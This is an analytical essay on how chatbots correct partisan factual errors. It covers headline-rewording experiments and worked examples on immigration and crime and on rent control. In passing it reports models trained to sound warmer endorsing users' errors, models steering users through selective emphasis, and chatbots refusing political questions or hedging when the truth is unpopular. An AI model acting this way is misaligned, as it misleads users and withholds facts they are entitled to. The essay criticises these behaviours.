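Giving evidence is usually better than appealing to authority. Victor thinks his chatbot is right only 55% of the time, so its bare verdict barely moves him. Telling him that experts agree may work no better if he distrusts them too. Whether a table of tax receipts persuades him depends much less on his opinion of the chatbot, because he can open the table himself. This fits the experiments on election fraud, in which Republicans changed their minds more after a conversation about the evidence than after a simple statement that the claim was incorrect.

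Another technique, which psychologists call bypassing, is to offer a true and favourable fact instead of, or as well as, attacking the false claim. Someone who believes that immigrants raise crime might read that immigrants start a lot of businesses, which may feel less like a rebuke. But if the chatbot leaves out the crime figures, it hasn't answered the question, and the user still believes something false. Even if it includes them, it is adding the business fact to make the user like immigration more. A campaign group can do that openly, but OpenAI's 2025 rules list selective emphasis among the ways a model might steer people towards an agenda.

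Rewording partisan text has had mixed results. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) asked 179 Republicans to rate ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal channel. They chose headlines that conservatives in a pilot had found especially untrustworthy. Participants saw some headlines in their original form and others after a language model had replaced the emotive words with milder ones. The milder words had no effect on how trustworthy or complete the headlines seemed, or on how willing people were to consider the views they expressed.

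In a second experiment, the language model changed the headlines' framing as well as their wording. Conservatives rated the new versions higher on all three measures, and liberals did not react against them. For example, milder wording might change the invented headline "Heartless governor attacks struggling renters" to "Uncaring governor opposes renters in difficulty", which still takes the same side. Reframing might produce "Governor ends rent control: what tenants and landlords can expect".

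These were opinion headlines, not corrections, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that tells someone they are wrong. It does suggest that a company can't fix a slanted answer by softening its adjectives.

Feroz and Kunst also had six language models simulate the participants. The simulated conservatives responded well to the milder words, which had no effect on the real ones. In the second experiment, all six models wrongly predicted that reframing would work best on people who identified strongly with their political side, and three wrongly predicted a backlash among liberals. A company that tests its corrections on simulated partisans may therefore choose wording that works only in simulation.

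### A worked example from the right: immigrants and crime

Suppose a user writes, "Immigrants commit more crime than people born in the US, don't they?" This is a factual claim that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to believe, and the evidence is mostly against it. Here is a short answer under each policy.

| Policy | Answer | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the evidence | "Arrest and prison records generally show lower crime rates among immigrants. In Texas, which checks the immigration status of people it arrests, that includes people in the country illegally. Most states don't keep such records, so the evidence on that group is thinner." | It answers the question, points to records the user can look up, and admits the weak spot. | Some users will take it as an attack on their side. |
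| Report who believes what | "Most researchers who study this think immigrants commit less crime. Many Republicans think they commit more, and most Democrats disagree." | It describes the dispute accurately. | It gives no reasons and labels each answer with a party. |
| Present both sides | "Some people say illegal immigration brings crime. Others say immigrants obey the law because they fear deportation." | It offends almost nobody. | It suggests the evidence is evenly balanced. |
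| Decline | "I can't discuss political topics." | It contains no false claim about crime. | It treats public records as a matter of opinion and leaves the user misinformed. |

The plain answer is the best of these, and another sentence would improve it: "More people still means some additional crimes, even at a lower rate, and how much immigration to allow is a separate question." This acknowledges a fact that matters to people who want less immigration, and it keeps the chatbot from using a crime rate to settle a dispute about values. For example, a user might reasonably believe that a government has a special duty to prevent crimes by people it could have kept out.

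### A worked example from the left: rent control

Suppose someone writes, "Rent control gives a city more affordable housing, doesn't it?" Many Democrats believe this. Most economists think that rent control reduces the supply of rental homes, but they disagree more about the size of the effect and whether milder schemes also have it. The question therefore falls somewhere between those with strong evidence for one answer and those on which experts are divided.

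| Policy | Answer | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the evidence | "It helps the tenants it covers, who pay less and tend to stay longer. But it usually leaves fewer homes to rent. After San Francisco extended rent control in 1994, many landlords converted or redeveloped their buildings. How much this happens depends on the rules." | It grants what is right in the claim and shows how the harm comes about. | It is longer, and one city may not be typical. |
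| Report who believes what | "In surveys, few economists agree that rent control has improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. Many Democrats and tenants' groups support it." | It shows how lopsided expert opinion is. | It relies on authority, and supporting a policy isn't the same as believing that it adds homes. |
| Present both sides | "Supporters say it protects tenants from sudden rises. Opponents say it discourages landlords from providing homes." | It helps someone who is deciding whether they favour the policy. | The user can't tell that both statements are largely right. |
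| Decline | "I can't discuss political topics." | It contains no false claim about housing. | It withholds evidence that a tenant or a voter could use. |

Presenting both sides does less harm here than it did with immigrants and crime, because each side is partly right. Someone who reads that answer will learn less than they could, but won't learn anything false.

This difference gives a developer an easy way to be biased without writing a false sentence. A chatbot might tell Republicans plainly that immigrants commit less crime, and give Democrats a balanced pair of arguments about rent control. The developer could defend each answer separately, and the bias would show only when someone compared them. OpenAI's test compares different slants on the same topic, so it isn't designed to catch this. Testers would need to collect false claims from both parties, match them by the strength of the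 evidence against them, and check whether the chatbot corrects both sets equally plainly.

### When tailoring the tone changes the content

The most serious objection to this advice about wording is that a company may start by adapting the tone of its answers to each group and end up adapting the facts. Training a model to sound warmer has already made it more likely to endorse users' errors. In the headline experiments, the harmless change of using milder words had no effect. Reframing the headlines worked, but it changed what they emphasised, which is part of their content.

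OpenAI's 2026 rules have the same problem. Newsroom America reports that under these rules the model should adapt its style to people's preferences and use past conversations and memories to judge what they want. The model may guess that a user wants a gentler style, though it isn't allowed to guess that the user wants a conservative perspective. But a gentler answer about tax cuts can easily leave out the deficit.

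Andrew Hall, who helped run the study in which Americans of both parties saw a left-wing slant in chatbots' answers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that companies could measure such perceptions and adjust their models to win broader trust. On questions of fact, this would add to the pressure on models by teaching them to hedge whenever the truth was unpopular with enough people.

Under a stricter procedure, the model would write the verdict, the figures and the important caveats before it is given any information about the user's politics, and could change only the wording afterwards. The company could then check the result by asking the same question as a Republican and as a Democrat and comparing the factual claims in the two answers. It is reasonable to expect these to match, since several assistants already give climate sceptics and believers nearly identical answers.

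The procedure should also cover sources. A correction works better when it cites the user's own side, so a chatbot might quote a conservative economist to Republicans and a liberal one to Democrats. If the economists disagree on anything important, the two groups will learn different things. Citing both economists to everyone avoids this, though the correction may persuade slightly fewer people because each user will also see a source they distrust.

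Users could also ask the chatbot whether it would have given different facts to someone who votes the other way. Evans and colleagues warn that judges find it hard to verify what an AI reports about itself, but anyone can easily check this answer by opening a new conversation and asking the original question as a supporter of the other party.
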